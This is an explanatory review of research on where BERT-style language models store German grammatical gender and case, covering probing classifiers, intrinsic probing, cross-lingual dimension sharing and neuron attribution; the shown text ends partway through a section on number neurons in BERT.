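# Locating grammatical gender and case in the weights of BERT-style language models

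## German articles and how a masked language model predicts them

German has six singular words for "the", and the choice among them depends on the gender and case of the noun that follows. BERT-style language models choose correctly almost every time. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a neural network that learned language by predicting words hidden from it in ordinary text, and several groups have since trained similar models on German. Nobody programmed German grammar into these models, so whatever they have learned about gender and case is stored in their hundred million or more numbers. Researchers have tried several ways to find where. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used the articles as a test case and asked which numbers would have to change for a model to prefer a different article.

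### Gender, case and agreement

Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and for most nouns this gender has nothing to do with sex. Krifka (1999), in *Kasus-Synkretismus im Deutschen in typologischer Perspektive*, uses everyday objects as examples: *der Tisch* (the table) is masculine, *die Kerze* (the candle) is feminine and *das Bett* (the bed) is neuter. Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, defines a language as having gender only if different types of noun require different forms in other words, which linguists call agreement. In Russian, even the verb "lay" changes form depending on whether a magazine, a book or a letter lay on the table. In German, the article changes, and so do adjectives and pronouns.

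Case marks a noun's role in the sentence. German has four cases. Roughly, the nominative marks the subject, the accusative the direct object, the dative the recipient and the genitive the possessor, but prepositions and some verbs also require a particular case. English shows these roles mostly through word order and keeps case only in pronouns such as "he", "him" and "his".

A reader can seldom tell a German noun's case from the noun alone. Seeker and Kuhn list the forms of *Hund* (dog) and *Frau* (woman) in *Morphological and Syntactic Case in Statistical Dependency Parsing*. In the singular, *Hund* changes only in the genitive, to *Hundes*, and *Frau* never changes. The article has to match its noun in gender, number and case, so it carries most of the information that the noun lacks.

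### Twelve cells, six forms

Three genders and four cases give twelve combinations in the singular. Each combination, such as masculine nominative, is a cell.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Only six different words fill the twelve cells. *Der* serves three of them, *die*, *das*, *dem* and *des* serve two each, and only *den* has a single cell to itself. Linguists call this sharing of one form among several functions syncretism. German used to have less of it. van Trijp (2012), in *Not as Awful as it Seems*, counts at least twelve distinct forms in Old High German, plural included, against six today. (The modern plural reuses *die*, *den* and *der*, which adds further ambiguity, but studies of the singular articles leave it aside.)

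Three sentences show *der* in its three cells. The first two are van Trijp's.

- *Der Hund beißt den Mann.* "The dog bites the man." The dog is the subject, so *der* is masculine nominative.
- *Die Kinder gaben der Lehrerin die Zeichnung.* "The children gave the (female) teacher the drawing." The teacher receives something, so *der* is feminine dative.
- *Das Buch der Lehrerin ist neu.* "The teacher's book is new." The teacher owns something, so *der* is feminine genitive.

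The words *der Lehrerin* are identical in the last two sentences, and a reader can tell their case only from the rest of the sentence. This makes it harder to study a language model by its answers, because a model could correctly predict *der* in all three places whether it distinguishes three grammatical situations or has only learned that *der* tends to occur near words like these.

### Filling in a hidden article

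A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In *Das Kind spielt mit ___ Hund* ("The child is playing with the dog"), the missing word is an article. The preposition *mit* ("with") always takes the dative and *Hund* is masculine, so the article is *dem*, the masculine dative form of "the".

Neither the preposition nor the noun determines the article alone. *Mit* narrows the choice to *dem* or *der*, and *Hund* leaves *der*, *den* and *dem* open (it excludes *des*, because the genitive would be *Hundes*). Replacing *Hund* with *Katze* (cat, feminine) changes *dem* to *der*, while replacing *mit* with *ohne* ("without", which takes the accusative) changes *dem* to *den*.

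The model receives the sentence with a special marker in the gap and returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Some probability may go to *einem* ("a") or *seinem* ("his"), which are just as grammatical here, so a researcher studying articles looks only at the probabilities of particular articles.

This research favours masked models because the noun that determines the article's gender nearly always comes after the gap. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so it has to predict the article before it reaches the noun. To include two such models in their comparison, Drechsel and colleagues had to add a small classifier that uses the positions just after the gap.

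### Layers, activations, neurons and weights

The model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. In a standard-size BERT, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers revise it in turn. Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, each vector takes in information from the vectors at other places in the sentence, which is how information about *mit* or *Hund* can reach the gap. The feed-forward stage then processes each vector separately, expanding its 768 numbers into 3,072 and compressing these back to 768. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the gap into a score for each vocabulary entry and the scores into probabilities.

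Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence, and they change whenever the sentence changes. An activation dimension is one position in a word's vector, and an MLP neuron is one of the 3,072 intermediate units in a feed-forward block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older name for this kind of block).

Weights are the numbers a network learns during training. After training, they stay the same for every sentence and determine how the network computes its activations. An MLP neuron has 768 weights leading into it and 768 leading out. GermanBERT, the smallest model in the study by Drechsel and colleagues, has 109 million weights.

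Training adjusts the weights by means of an error score. If the correct word is *dem* and the model gives it probability *p*, the error is

L = −log *p*.

The error L is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when *p* is 1. The weight gradient gives, for each weight, how fast L would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. During training, a program computes the gradient and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A researcher can also compute the gradient on a finished model without changing it, and can use any target word, even a wrong one. For example, setting the target to *der* where *dem* is correct shows which weight changes would make *der* more likely.

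Some papers use "neuron" to mean an activation dimension, others an MLP neuron, and a few a single weight. In their abstract, Drechsel and colleagues report overlap among the "most affected neurons", but the counts in the body of the paper are of weights. The distinction matters because a thousand MLP neurons would be nearly 3 percent of those in a standard BERT, while a thousand weights are about 0.001 percent of GermanBERT's. A thousand activation dimensions would be more than any one word's vector contains.

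### Three meanings of "located"

If a paper reports that gender is located in the eighth layer of a model, the claim could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a model represents grammatical gender in layer eight could mean that a small classifier, trained on that layer's activations, can tell masculine nouns from feminine ones. This would show that the information is present, but Drechsel and colleagues stress that it would not show that the model's predictions depend on it. They mention earlier work which found that nouns of the same gender lie closer together in a model's vector space. Such clusters could arise simply because those nouns appear next to the same articles in the training text, and the layers that choose the article might never use them.

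The claim could also be one of attribution, where a researcher starts from a prediction, such as *dem* in the sentence about the dog, and estimates how much each part of the network contributed to it. This is more closely tied to the model's actual behaviour than a classifier is. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how to divide credit among parts that act jointly, so two scoring methods can rank the same parts differently.

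Or it could mean that changing something in layer eight changes the article. This is the only one of the three that tests cause and effect directly, but the experiment can also mislead. Erasing an entire layer will disrupt the prediction of the article along with everything else the model does, so the experimenter has to show that unrelated predictions survive. Even a clean result doesn't show what the altered part does. If the change makes *der* less likely before *Hund*, the altered part may be involved in the masculine nominative, or in the word *der* wherever it occurs.

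### How reliably models get German gender right

Recent measurements show that the models are very good at German in plain cases. If they were poor at it, this work would not be worth much effort. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, May 2026) tests whether seven models match German pronouns to the people they refer to. A typical item is *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet*, "The (female) vet said that ___ does not work at weekends". The models had to choose between *er* (he), *sie* (she) and two recently coined gender-neutral pronouns, *en* and *xier*. Four of the seven models are BERT-style, and one of these, GBERT-large, is also in the article study.

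Mewes and colleagues tested the models with a forced choice. They put each pronoun in the gap, computed the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of the resulting sentence, and counted the highest-scoring pronoun as the answer. On 240 sentences without preceding context, all seven models were close to perfect for masculine and feminine nouns, although the BERT-style models have at most about 340 million weights and the others have 8 to 70 billion. For the gender-neutral nouns, the models almost never chose either of the new pronouns unless an earlier sentence had already used one. These forms are rare in ordinary text, and the failure suggests that how well the models handle agreement depends heavily on the text they have seen. For *en*, the researchers suspect that the way models split words into pieces also contributes.

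Performance fell sharply when the researchers put sentences about a second person, with a different pronoun, before the gap. Averaged over conditions with zero to five such sentences, accuracy was about 67 percent for *er* and 63 percent for *sie*, while human annotators got all 600 items in a sample right. In 79 to 95 percent of their errors, the BERT-style models repeated the second person's pronoun. These errors lie at least partly in working out who is meant, so they are not plain failures of gender agreement. A sentence in which the vet says that "he" does not work at weekends is good German if "he" is someone else.

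Another reason GRUFF is an imperfect guide to article prediction is that its sentences show the model both the article and the noun. For example, *die* together with the feminine ending *-in* in *Tierärztin* already points to *sie*. A model filling in a hidden article has no visible article on that noun to copy from, and the noun's ending often doesn't reveal its gender either. Nothing in the form of *Tisch*, for instance, marks it as masculine. The task is easier in one respect, because the noun is usually only a word or two away. Drechsel and colleagues describe the models' article predictions as often so confident that they caused technical problems. Few would dispute that BERT-style models can pick the right article in an ordinary sentence, but how they do it is still an open question.

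### A rule, or links between contexts and words

Drechsel and colleagues contrast two hypotheses about how the model predicts the article. The rule-encoding hypothesis is that the model determines the gender and case internally and derives the article from them. The memorisation hypothesis is that it has stored associations between contexts and articles and does not use the grammatical rule.

Van Trijp's study gives a working example of how a rule can look in a hand-written grammar. Each word has a grid of gender, number and case combinations, with the impossible ones crossed out. The grid for *die* leaves open the feminine singular and the plural, each in the nominative or the accusative. The grid for *Kinder* (children) excludes every singular, so combining the two leaves only the plural readings. For the missing article in *mit ___ Hund*, the same procedure would combine the dative from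 *mit* with the masculine singular from *Hund*, which leaves one cell, containing *dem*. A neural network would need some internal quantity that stands for "masculine" and is the same for *Hund* and *Tisch*, and another for "dative" that is the same after *mit* and after *gaben* ("gave"), but it would not need to store them in a grid.

Both hypotheses involve memorisation. Nobody can deduce that the German word for table is masculine and the word for candle feminine, so even a speaker who follows the rules perfectly has memorised the gender of *Tisch*, along with the fact that *mit* takes the dative. The difference is that a rule combines the two remembered facts in a shared representation of gender and case, while a memorised link goes directly from something like "*mit*, then *Hund*" to *dem*. A model could also use direct links for common phrases and something more general for rare ones,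 and it could treat gender as a shared variable without doing the same for case.

A model that has learned the rule for German articles and one that has mainly learned where each article goes give the same answers on familiar sentences, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Invented nouns are a better test because no model can have memorised them, and Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier work in which even strong models inflected such nouns unevenly. Their own approach instead relies on syncretism, where one form serves several combinations of gender and case. For example, *der* is the article for both *Hund* in the nominative and *Lehrerin* in the dative. If a model produces the two by rule, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. If it has mainly learned where the word *der* goes, a change aimed at the article before *Hund* may well affect the one before *Lehrerin*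 too.

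## Reading gender and case from activations with trained classifiers

Researchers looked for gender and case in models' activations for years before anyone tried to change German articles by editing weights. They usually used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a word's grammatical label from the numbers the model computes for that word. If a probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the label can be predicted from those numbers. It is harder to tell whether the success comes from the model's representations or from what the probe learned in training, and whether the model itself uses the information.

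### A probe step by step

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 probing tasks across 42 languages, including ten for German. Each task combines a language, a part of speech and a grammatical feature, such as German, nouns and case. It has 2,000 sentences for training the probe, 200 for tuning it and 200 for testing it, with one target word per sentence. The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a public collection of texts with grammatical labels for each word.

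Suppose the sentence is *Das Kind spielt mit dem Hund*, the target is *Hund* and the label is "dative". A program runs the whole sentence through a frozen language model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. Each of the twelve layers produces a vector of 768 numbers for *Hund*. If the model has split the word into pieces, the probe nearly always uses the vector of the last piece. Acs and colleagues multiply each of the vectors from the input layer and the twelve layers by a factor that the probe learns, then add the results to get a single vector of 768 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer of 50 units turns this vector into a probability for each case.

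Training adjusts only the small network and the thirteen factors, about 40,000 numbers in all. Of the two language models in the study, multilingual BERT (mBERT) has 178 million weights and covers 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa has 278 million weights and covers 100 languages.

The score is the probe's accuracy on the 200 test sentences. No word is a target in both training and test, so the probe cannot succeed by memorizing the gender of particular words, such as masculine *Hund*.

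### Scores for German nouns

Averaged over all 247 tasks, the probes were right 90.4 percent of the time on mBERT and 91.8 percent on XLM-RoBERTa. Some of this accuracy might come from the probes' 2,000 training sentences rather than from the language model. To estimate how much, Acs and colleagues trained a baseline on the same sentences. They used a character LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one letter at a time. It had about as many parameters as the probe and no earlier exposure to any language, and it reached 85.0 percent. The gap between the two scores is therefore a better measure of the pre-trained model's contribution than the 90 percent. The gap is about five points overall and eight to twelve points for the gender and case of nouns.

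| Accuracy in percent | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 247 tasks | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Noun gender, all languages | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 |
| Noun case, all languages | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 |
| German noun case | 72.9 | 80.7 | – |
| German proper-noun gender | 70.4 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| German proper-noun case | 66.6 | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The article does not report a separate score for the gender of German common nouns. The closest figures are the average over 32 languages and the score for German proper nouns. It does give figures for German case, but they are poor. Predicting the case of German proper nouns is among the ten hardest tasks in the collection, and mBERT beats the character LSTM on it by two percentage points, or four test sentences.

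Acs and colleagues attribute the low scores for noun case to German grammar, in which the noun hardly ever shows its case and syncretism leaves the article ambiguous. Proper nouns pose a further difficulty because many consist of several words, any of which may be the target.

These scores are surprisingly low given the near-perfect choice of articles and pronouns in other experiments, though most of those used different models. A model may keep the case of *dem Hund* mainly in the vector for *dem*, where a probe on *Hund* would miss it. The probes may also need more than 2,000 training examples, since in a separate test they kept improving as their training data grew towards that number. A low score shows only that this probe could not read the case from this word's vector, and the information may still be elsewhere in the network.

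### Which words supply the information

To find out which words in a sentence the probes depended on, Acs and colleagues replaced some of them with the model's mask token, retrained the probes on the altered sentences and measured the drop in accuracy. Masking the target word reduced accuracy the most. On mBERT, it lowered the average from 90.4 to 75.8 percent. Masking the two words before the target lowered it to 88.4 percent, masking the two words after it to 89.1 percent, and masking all four to 86.0 percent. Shuffling the rest of the sentence lowered it to 84.6 percent.

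The averages include languages such as Finnish, in which a word's ending shows its case and the context hardly matters. Across the whole collection, hiding context reduced probe accuracy more for case than for gender, number or tense. In the Germanic languages, hiding the two preceding words moderately reduced the accuracy of the case probes, while hiding the two following words slightly increased it.

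Hiding a word or two can miss information that the sentence supplies twice. If an article and an adjective both reveal the case, the probe loses little when either one disappears. Acs and colleagues therefore also computed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are nine positions: the target word, the three words on each side of it, and one position each for everything further to the left and to the right. For every subset S of these positions, they hid all the others and measured the accuracy. They rescaled the result to a value v(S) that is 0 when everything is hidden and 100 when nothing is. The share of position i is

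φ(i) = (1/9) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / B(8, |S|),

where S runs over all subsets of the other eight positions and B(8, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. In words, φ(i) is the average gain from revealing position i, taken over every possible state of the other positions. The nine shares add up to 100. Each task required 2⁹ = 512 separate runs.

In mBERT, the target word accounted for 58.9 percent of the total, the words to its left for 24.3 percent and the words to its right for 16.7 percent. The left side contributed more than the right in 172 of the 247 tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the languages, because mBERT's design favours neither direction and the asymmetry was even stronger in the character LSTM. They caution that most of their languages are European and that nearly a third of the tasks are Slavic.

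German is one of the exceptions to the usual pattern. The preceding word, typically an article, was more informative about the case of a German noun than the noun itself. The following word, usually the noun, was the most informative about the gender and number of a German adjective. A masked article depends on both neighbours, so the general finding about left context doesn't reliably show what a model needs to fill the gap in *mit ___ Hund*.

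The probes on nouns could also use a visible article, which the models that Drechsel and colleagues tested did not have. A probe that labels *Hund* as dative in *mit dem Hund* may be relying on information from *dem*. If so, its success is little evidence of how a model chooses the article.

### Memorised words and control tasks

A classifier with 40,000 parameters can memorise the labels of many words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the control task to check for this, and Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) adapted it to mBERT in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*. In a control task, researchers give each distinct word a random label, so every occurrence of *Hund* might be labelled feminine and every occurrence of *Tisch* neuter. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a classifier that predicts them well must have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang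 define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. If a classifier reaches 90 percent on real genders and 85 percent on random ones, its selectivity is five points, and the 90 percent is weak evidence about the language model.

Shapiro and colleagues trained linear probes to predict many grammatical features at once in seven languages. These probes have no hidden layer, so they can learn only simple relationships. The best probe for each language scored between 0.83 and 0.97 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, and did far better than on the control task. Selectivity was lowest in the lower layers, where memorising is easier because vectors still resemble the model's fixed entries for individual words.

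The best layer in their experiments was the sixth of twelve, and scores declined towards the top. Acs and colleagues found a different profile when they probed single layers. Accuracy at the input layer was about ten points below their usual score, but it caught up in the upper layers. Their main probes also weighted the layers fairly evenly, with the largest weight never much more than twice the smallest. The two studies used different languages, labels and scores, so the profiles need not contradict each other. Both suggest that grammatical labels are readable over a broad range of layers, and neither supports locating gender or case in a single layer.

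Acs and colleagues guarded against memorisation mainly by using different target words for training and testing. Linear versions of their probes scored within a quarter of a percentage point of the originals, which suggests that the hidden layer added little to accuracy. They also probed networks with mBERT's structure but random weights. Accuracy was still 67.0 percent when every weight was random, and 73.5 percent when the layers were random but the word vectors were trained. Always guessing the most common label would have given 41.0 percent.

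Even a random network can be useful to a probe. Acs and colleagues conclude that probes on such networks use the identity of the word, as Zhang and Bowman had argued in 2018. Masking or shuffling the context made little difference to the scores, which were about the same as for the input layer alone. Word identity can help even when the test words are new, because the probe receives the last piece of a word, and many words can end in the same piece. For example, German nouns ending in *-ung* are almost always feminine, and even a random network gives that ending a recognisable vector.

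Acs and colleagues also suggest that trained models may memorise words and the arrangements in which they appeared. Their comparison with random networks cannot test this idea, because those networks had no training text to memorise. It does show that pre-training adds about 20 points, and that probes on trained models, unlike those on random ones, depend on the order of the surrounding words.

A probe that was not trained on the word *Tisch* may still label its gender correctly, either because the language model has memorised the gender or because an article or adjective in the sentence indicates it. A high score on sentences with visible articles could have either explanation.

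Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point to earlier experiments in which a model contained information it did not need for predicting words. In a 2022 review that Acs and colleagues cite, Belinkov makes the broader criticism that probing often reveals more about the classifier or the data than about the model.

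### Narrowing the label to a few dimensions

An ordinary probe uses all 768 numbers in a word's vector. To find out which of them matter, a researcher has to look for a small set of dimensions that predicts the label nearly as well. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call this intrinsic probing and state it as an optimisation problem. Let h be a word's vector, C a set of dimensions and h_C the vector with only those dimensions kept. The best set of at most k dimensions is

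C* = argmax_C Σ_n log p(π_n | h_C,n), with |C| ≤ k,

where n runs over words that the probe did not train on and π_n is the correct label of the nth word. The best set, in other words, is the one from which the probe gives the correct labels the highest probabilities.

Trying every set of dimensions is impossible, because 768 dimensions have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which tests each dimension alone and keeps the best, then tests each remaining dimension together with the first and keeps the best pair, and so on. This may miss a pair of dimensions that are useful only together. It is also slow, because choosing 50 dimensions takes more than 37,000 tests (768 for the first, 767 for the second, and so on), and with an ordinary probe each test requires training a new classifier.

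Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining with a probe made of bell curves. For each value v of a feature, such as masculine, they fitted a multidimensional normal distribution to the vectors of all words with that value. Its parameters are the average vector μ_v and a table S_v that records how the dimensions vary together. For a new word, the probability of v is

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, S_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, S_u),

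where N is the height of the bell curve at h, p(v) is how common the value is, and u runs over all values of the feature. To restrict this probe to dimensions 5 and 80, the program simply deletes all other entries from μ_v and S_v. One round of training therefore serves for every set in the search.

They applied the method in 36 languages to the last layer of mBERT and to fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Averaged over all languages and features, about 35 of mBERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of the information about a feature, compared with about ten for fastText. The article also charts how much information the best 2, 10 and 50 dimensions hold about gender and case separately, but it doesn't give the number of dimensions at which either levels off.

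The measure of information here is normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the vector fully determines the label and 0 if it adds nothing to knowing how common each label is. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred it to accuracy, which had been misleading. In Latin, their probe was right just over 65 percent of the time, but so was a rule that always picked the most frequent value.

The method's weakness is that it assumes activation values follow bell curves, and many do not. For some features, the estimated information began to fall as the search added dimensions. The true information cannot fall when a dimension is added, because a probe could ignore that dimension. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best estimate from any smaller set of dimensions, which is a lower limit that may be well below the true value.

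### One probe for every set of dimensions

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the bell curves with an ordinary linear classifier trained to cope with missing dimensions. In each training step, the program draws several random sets of dimensions C, replaces every number outside the set with zero, and adjusts the classifier to predict the label from what remains. This produces a single list of classifier weights, θ, that works tolerably for any set, so the greedy search can run without retraining.

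The sets are the "latent variable" of the title: the classifier's predictions are an average over sets that nobody observes,

p_θ(π | h) = Σ_C p_θ(π | C, h) p(C).

Since the sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, the program maximises a lower limit on its logarithm. For each training word, this limit is

E_q[log p_θ(π, C | h)] + H(q),

where q is a distribution from which the program draws its sets, E_q is the average over those draws, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how varied the draws are. In the simpler of two versions, q tosses a separate weighted coin for each dimension. Training adjusts the coins along with the classifier, so useful dimensions come up more often, while the entropy term keeps the others in play. Five draws per step were enough.

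Stańczak and colleagues tested the method on 29 combinations of language and feature in Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. They drew random sets of 50 dimensions and measured the normalised mutual information that each probe could extract. The better version of the new probe averaged 0.18, while the bell-curve probe averaged −1.20. A negative score means the probe gave high probability to wrong labels so often that guessing from the label frequencies would have scored better. With only ten dimensions, the bell-curve probe was competitive and often more accurate.

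A classifier shared among all sets of dimensions can extract less information than one trained for each set. On six combinations where Stańczak and colleagues had enough compute to retrain a probe for each random set of 50 dimensions, the retrained probes extracted 0.36 on average and the shared one 0.21. A set may therefore seem to hold little information partly because the probe was shared.

Scores for gender were higher in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders in these data, than in Polish and Russian, which have three. In Polish and Russian the information also rose more slowly as the search added dimensions, so gender is apparently more spread out in those languages. German was not among the six languages, but it also has three genders, so a figure such as 35 dimensions should not be applied to German gender without a test.

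### How far languages share dimensions

If mBERT used the same dimensions for gender in Polish and Spanish, those dimensions would be unlikely to represent particular Polish or Spanish words. The six-language study found signs of such sharing. The top 30 dimensions for case in Russian and Polish overlapped more than expected by chance, as did those for gender in several pairs of languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) covered 43 languages and three models, mBERT and two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa. It kept all forms of a noun or verb together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not recognise *Hundes* from having seen *Hund*.

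They found the 50 most informative dimensions for each feature in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. On average, pairs shared about ten of the 50, or 20 percent. Two random sets of 50 dimensions out of 768 would share about three.

The results behind the average vary widely. This table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

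| Feature | Language pairs | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa base | XLM-RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Most pairs of languages showed no demonstrable overlap in the dimensions that encode gender or case. Features with many possible values tended to overlap less, which may partly explain why case overlapped less than number. Overlap was greater between closely related languages and for languages with more training text. Except for number, overlap was generally greater in the smaller XLM-RoBERTa than in the larger one, and the researchers suggest that a model with less capacity has to reuse its dimensions. They tested German for case but not for gender.

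Shared dimensions are some evidence for an abstract category, but two related languages may also share dimensions because they have similar words in similar contexts. Nor does the overlap show that the model combines those dimensions in the same way in both languages.

### What a ranking of dimensions depends on

Antverg and Belinkov asked how much such lists owe to the method that produced them. They compared three ways of ranking mBERT's 768 dimensions. One was the greedy search with bell curves. Another trained a linear classifier on the full vector and ranked each dimension by the size of the classifier's weights for it. The last, which they introduced under the name Probeless, used no classifier at all. It takes the average vector q(z) for each value z of a feature and scores the dimensions by

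r = Σ_{z,z'} |q(z) − q(z')|.

For German gender, this would mean averaging the vectors of masculine, feminine and neuter nouns separately, then giving the top rank to the dimension where the three averages differ most.

Earlier studies tested each ranking with the same classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, because a good classifier can score well even with a bad ranking. To separate the two, they tested each classifier with the other methods' rankings, as well as with random and reversed rankings. They did this for 156 combinations of language, feature and layer, covering nine languages but not German.

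In nearly half of the combinations, every proper list beat a random one and the random one beat every reversed list, as one would hope. In the rest, one classifier could do better with a random or even a reversed list than the other could with the list made for it. The bell-curve classifier was sometimes stronger, helped by memorising words (its selectivity was lower), but in other cases it failed because the activations did not follow bell curves. For small sets, the linear classifier also did better with the bell-curve list than with its own.

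The three methods agreed to some extent. The number of dimensions in all three top-100 lists was always above the 1.7 expected by chance. But the number of dimensions that languages appeared to share depended partly on the ranking method. Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for grammatical number under the Probeless ranking, compared with 13 expected by chance. The bell-curve ranking rarely showed such consistency.

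Their other criticism concerned whether the model uses the top-ranked dimensions. When they altered these dimensions, the ones chosen by Probeless affected the model's predictions more than those chosen by either classifier, although Probeless had not been the best at helping probes. The dimensions from which a classifier can best read a feature overlap only partly with those the model relies on.

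### Gender directions in 2025 and 2026

Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how much usable information about gender carries over from one language to another, rather than listing dimensions. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, summarise the study as finding that information transfers best between languages with similar gender categories and that common ancestry matters less. If so, similar gender systems may partly explain the overlap between related languages in the earlier counts.

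In a June 2026 study, Xiao and Li look for a single direction in the 768-dimensional space along which masculine and feminine nouns differ. They want to separate grammatical gender from ideas about men and women. The Spanish word for moon, *luna*, is grammatically feminine, but writers also describe the moon in stereotypically feminine terms, so a model trained on their texts may learn both the grammatical gender and the stereotype.

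They collected about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. Each noun appeared in Wikipedia sentences and in ten neutral templates that describe it only as mentioned or observed in a text. They took last-layer vectors from mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and one model specific to each language, which made six combinations of language and model. They then estimated the gender direction in three ways. The centroid method subtracts the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, and the other two methods train linear classifiers and use the direction that best separates the classes. The centroid direction consists of the same differences that Probeless ranks by size, with their signs kept.

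Xiao and Li tested a direction by subtracting it from the vectors of nouns not used to estimate it and measuring how much the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrank. They measured the gap along a separate axis, between words for men and words for women. They repeated the test on pairs of occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz*. A good direction should close most of the gap for nouns that name things but little of it for occupation words, whose difference in meaning should remain.

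| Method, averaged over all settings | Gap closed for things | Gap kept for occupations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li infer from the centroid's success that grammatical gender is a general shift between two populations of nouns rather than a sharp boundary. But if the gap is the distance between the two group averages, as the formula suggests, the comparison favors the centroid method. The method uses the line between those averages as its direction, so subtracting that direction makes the averages equal.

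Xiao and Li's conclusion that templates without further weighting give the best directions also needs qualifying. Templates closed the gap between nouns better than Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations, but by at most 0.016. On the combined score, their main measure, unweighted Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six (mBERT in Spanish and XLM-RoBERTa in both languages). Giving less weight to nouns with strong male or female associations generally made the direction worse at closing the gap, except in XLM-RoBERTa, where it changed almost nothing.

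Xiao and Li note that their result may not extend to languages with three genders or with closer ties between gender and case, and German has both. Their templates also make the determiners agree with each noun. In Spanish, a masculine noun such as *sol* (sun) normally follows *el* and a feminine noun such as *luna* (moon) follows *la*, so a direction that separates the two groups could reflect either the noun's gender or the article next to it.

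## Attributing agreement to neurons and intervening on activations

Researchers start from a model's predictions to find out which grammatical information it uses, not only what a probe can read. Some trace a predicted word back to individual neurons and switch those neurons off. Others remove a feature from the activations, or swap it for its opposite, and check whether the prediction changes. Most of these experiments test number, as in *this horse* and *these horses*, so they bear on German gender and case only by analogy.

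### Scoring each neuron

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model recalls a fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, through two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used the same search on grammar. It gives every MLP neuron an attribution score for a particular sentence and its correct word:

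α = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ.

Here w is the neuron's normal activation in that sentence, P(v) is the probability of the correct word with the neuron's activation fixed at v, and P′ is the slope of P. As γ runs from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to w, and the integral averages the slopes along the way. If nothing else in the layer changes, the score equals P(w) − P(0), which is the probability the word would lose without the neuron. For example, if *those* normally has probability 0.80 and setting a neuron to zero lowers it to 0.74, that neuron's score is 0.06.

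The program then reduces thousands of scores to a short list of neurons. For each sentence, it selects the neurons that score at least 20 percent of the maximum. Niu and colleagues keep the neurons selected for at least 70 percent of the sentences, then raise or lower this 70 percent threshold in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remain.

This last step all but guarantees a short list, so its shortness proves little. Two other measurements are more informative. For English words like *this* and *those*, the search found only 1.86 neurons on average at the initial setting of 70 percent. Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the scores were from one sentence to the next. They scaled each sentence's list of scores to length 1, put the n lists side by side in a matrix and took its largest singular value, σ. The similarity is

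R² = (σ² − 1)/(n − 1),

which is 1 if all the lists are proportional to one another and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.56 for these words, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 that BERT showed for different types of fact.

### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. One pair is *Carl cures those horses* and the ungrammatical *Carl cures that horses*. The pairs contain 283 distinct combinations of determiner and noun. For each combination, the researchers placed it in all 1,000 sentence frames and ran a separate search on the standard-size English BERT.

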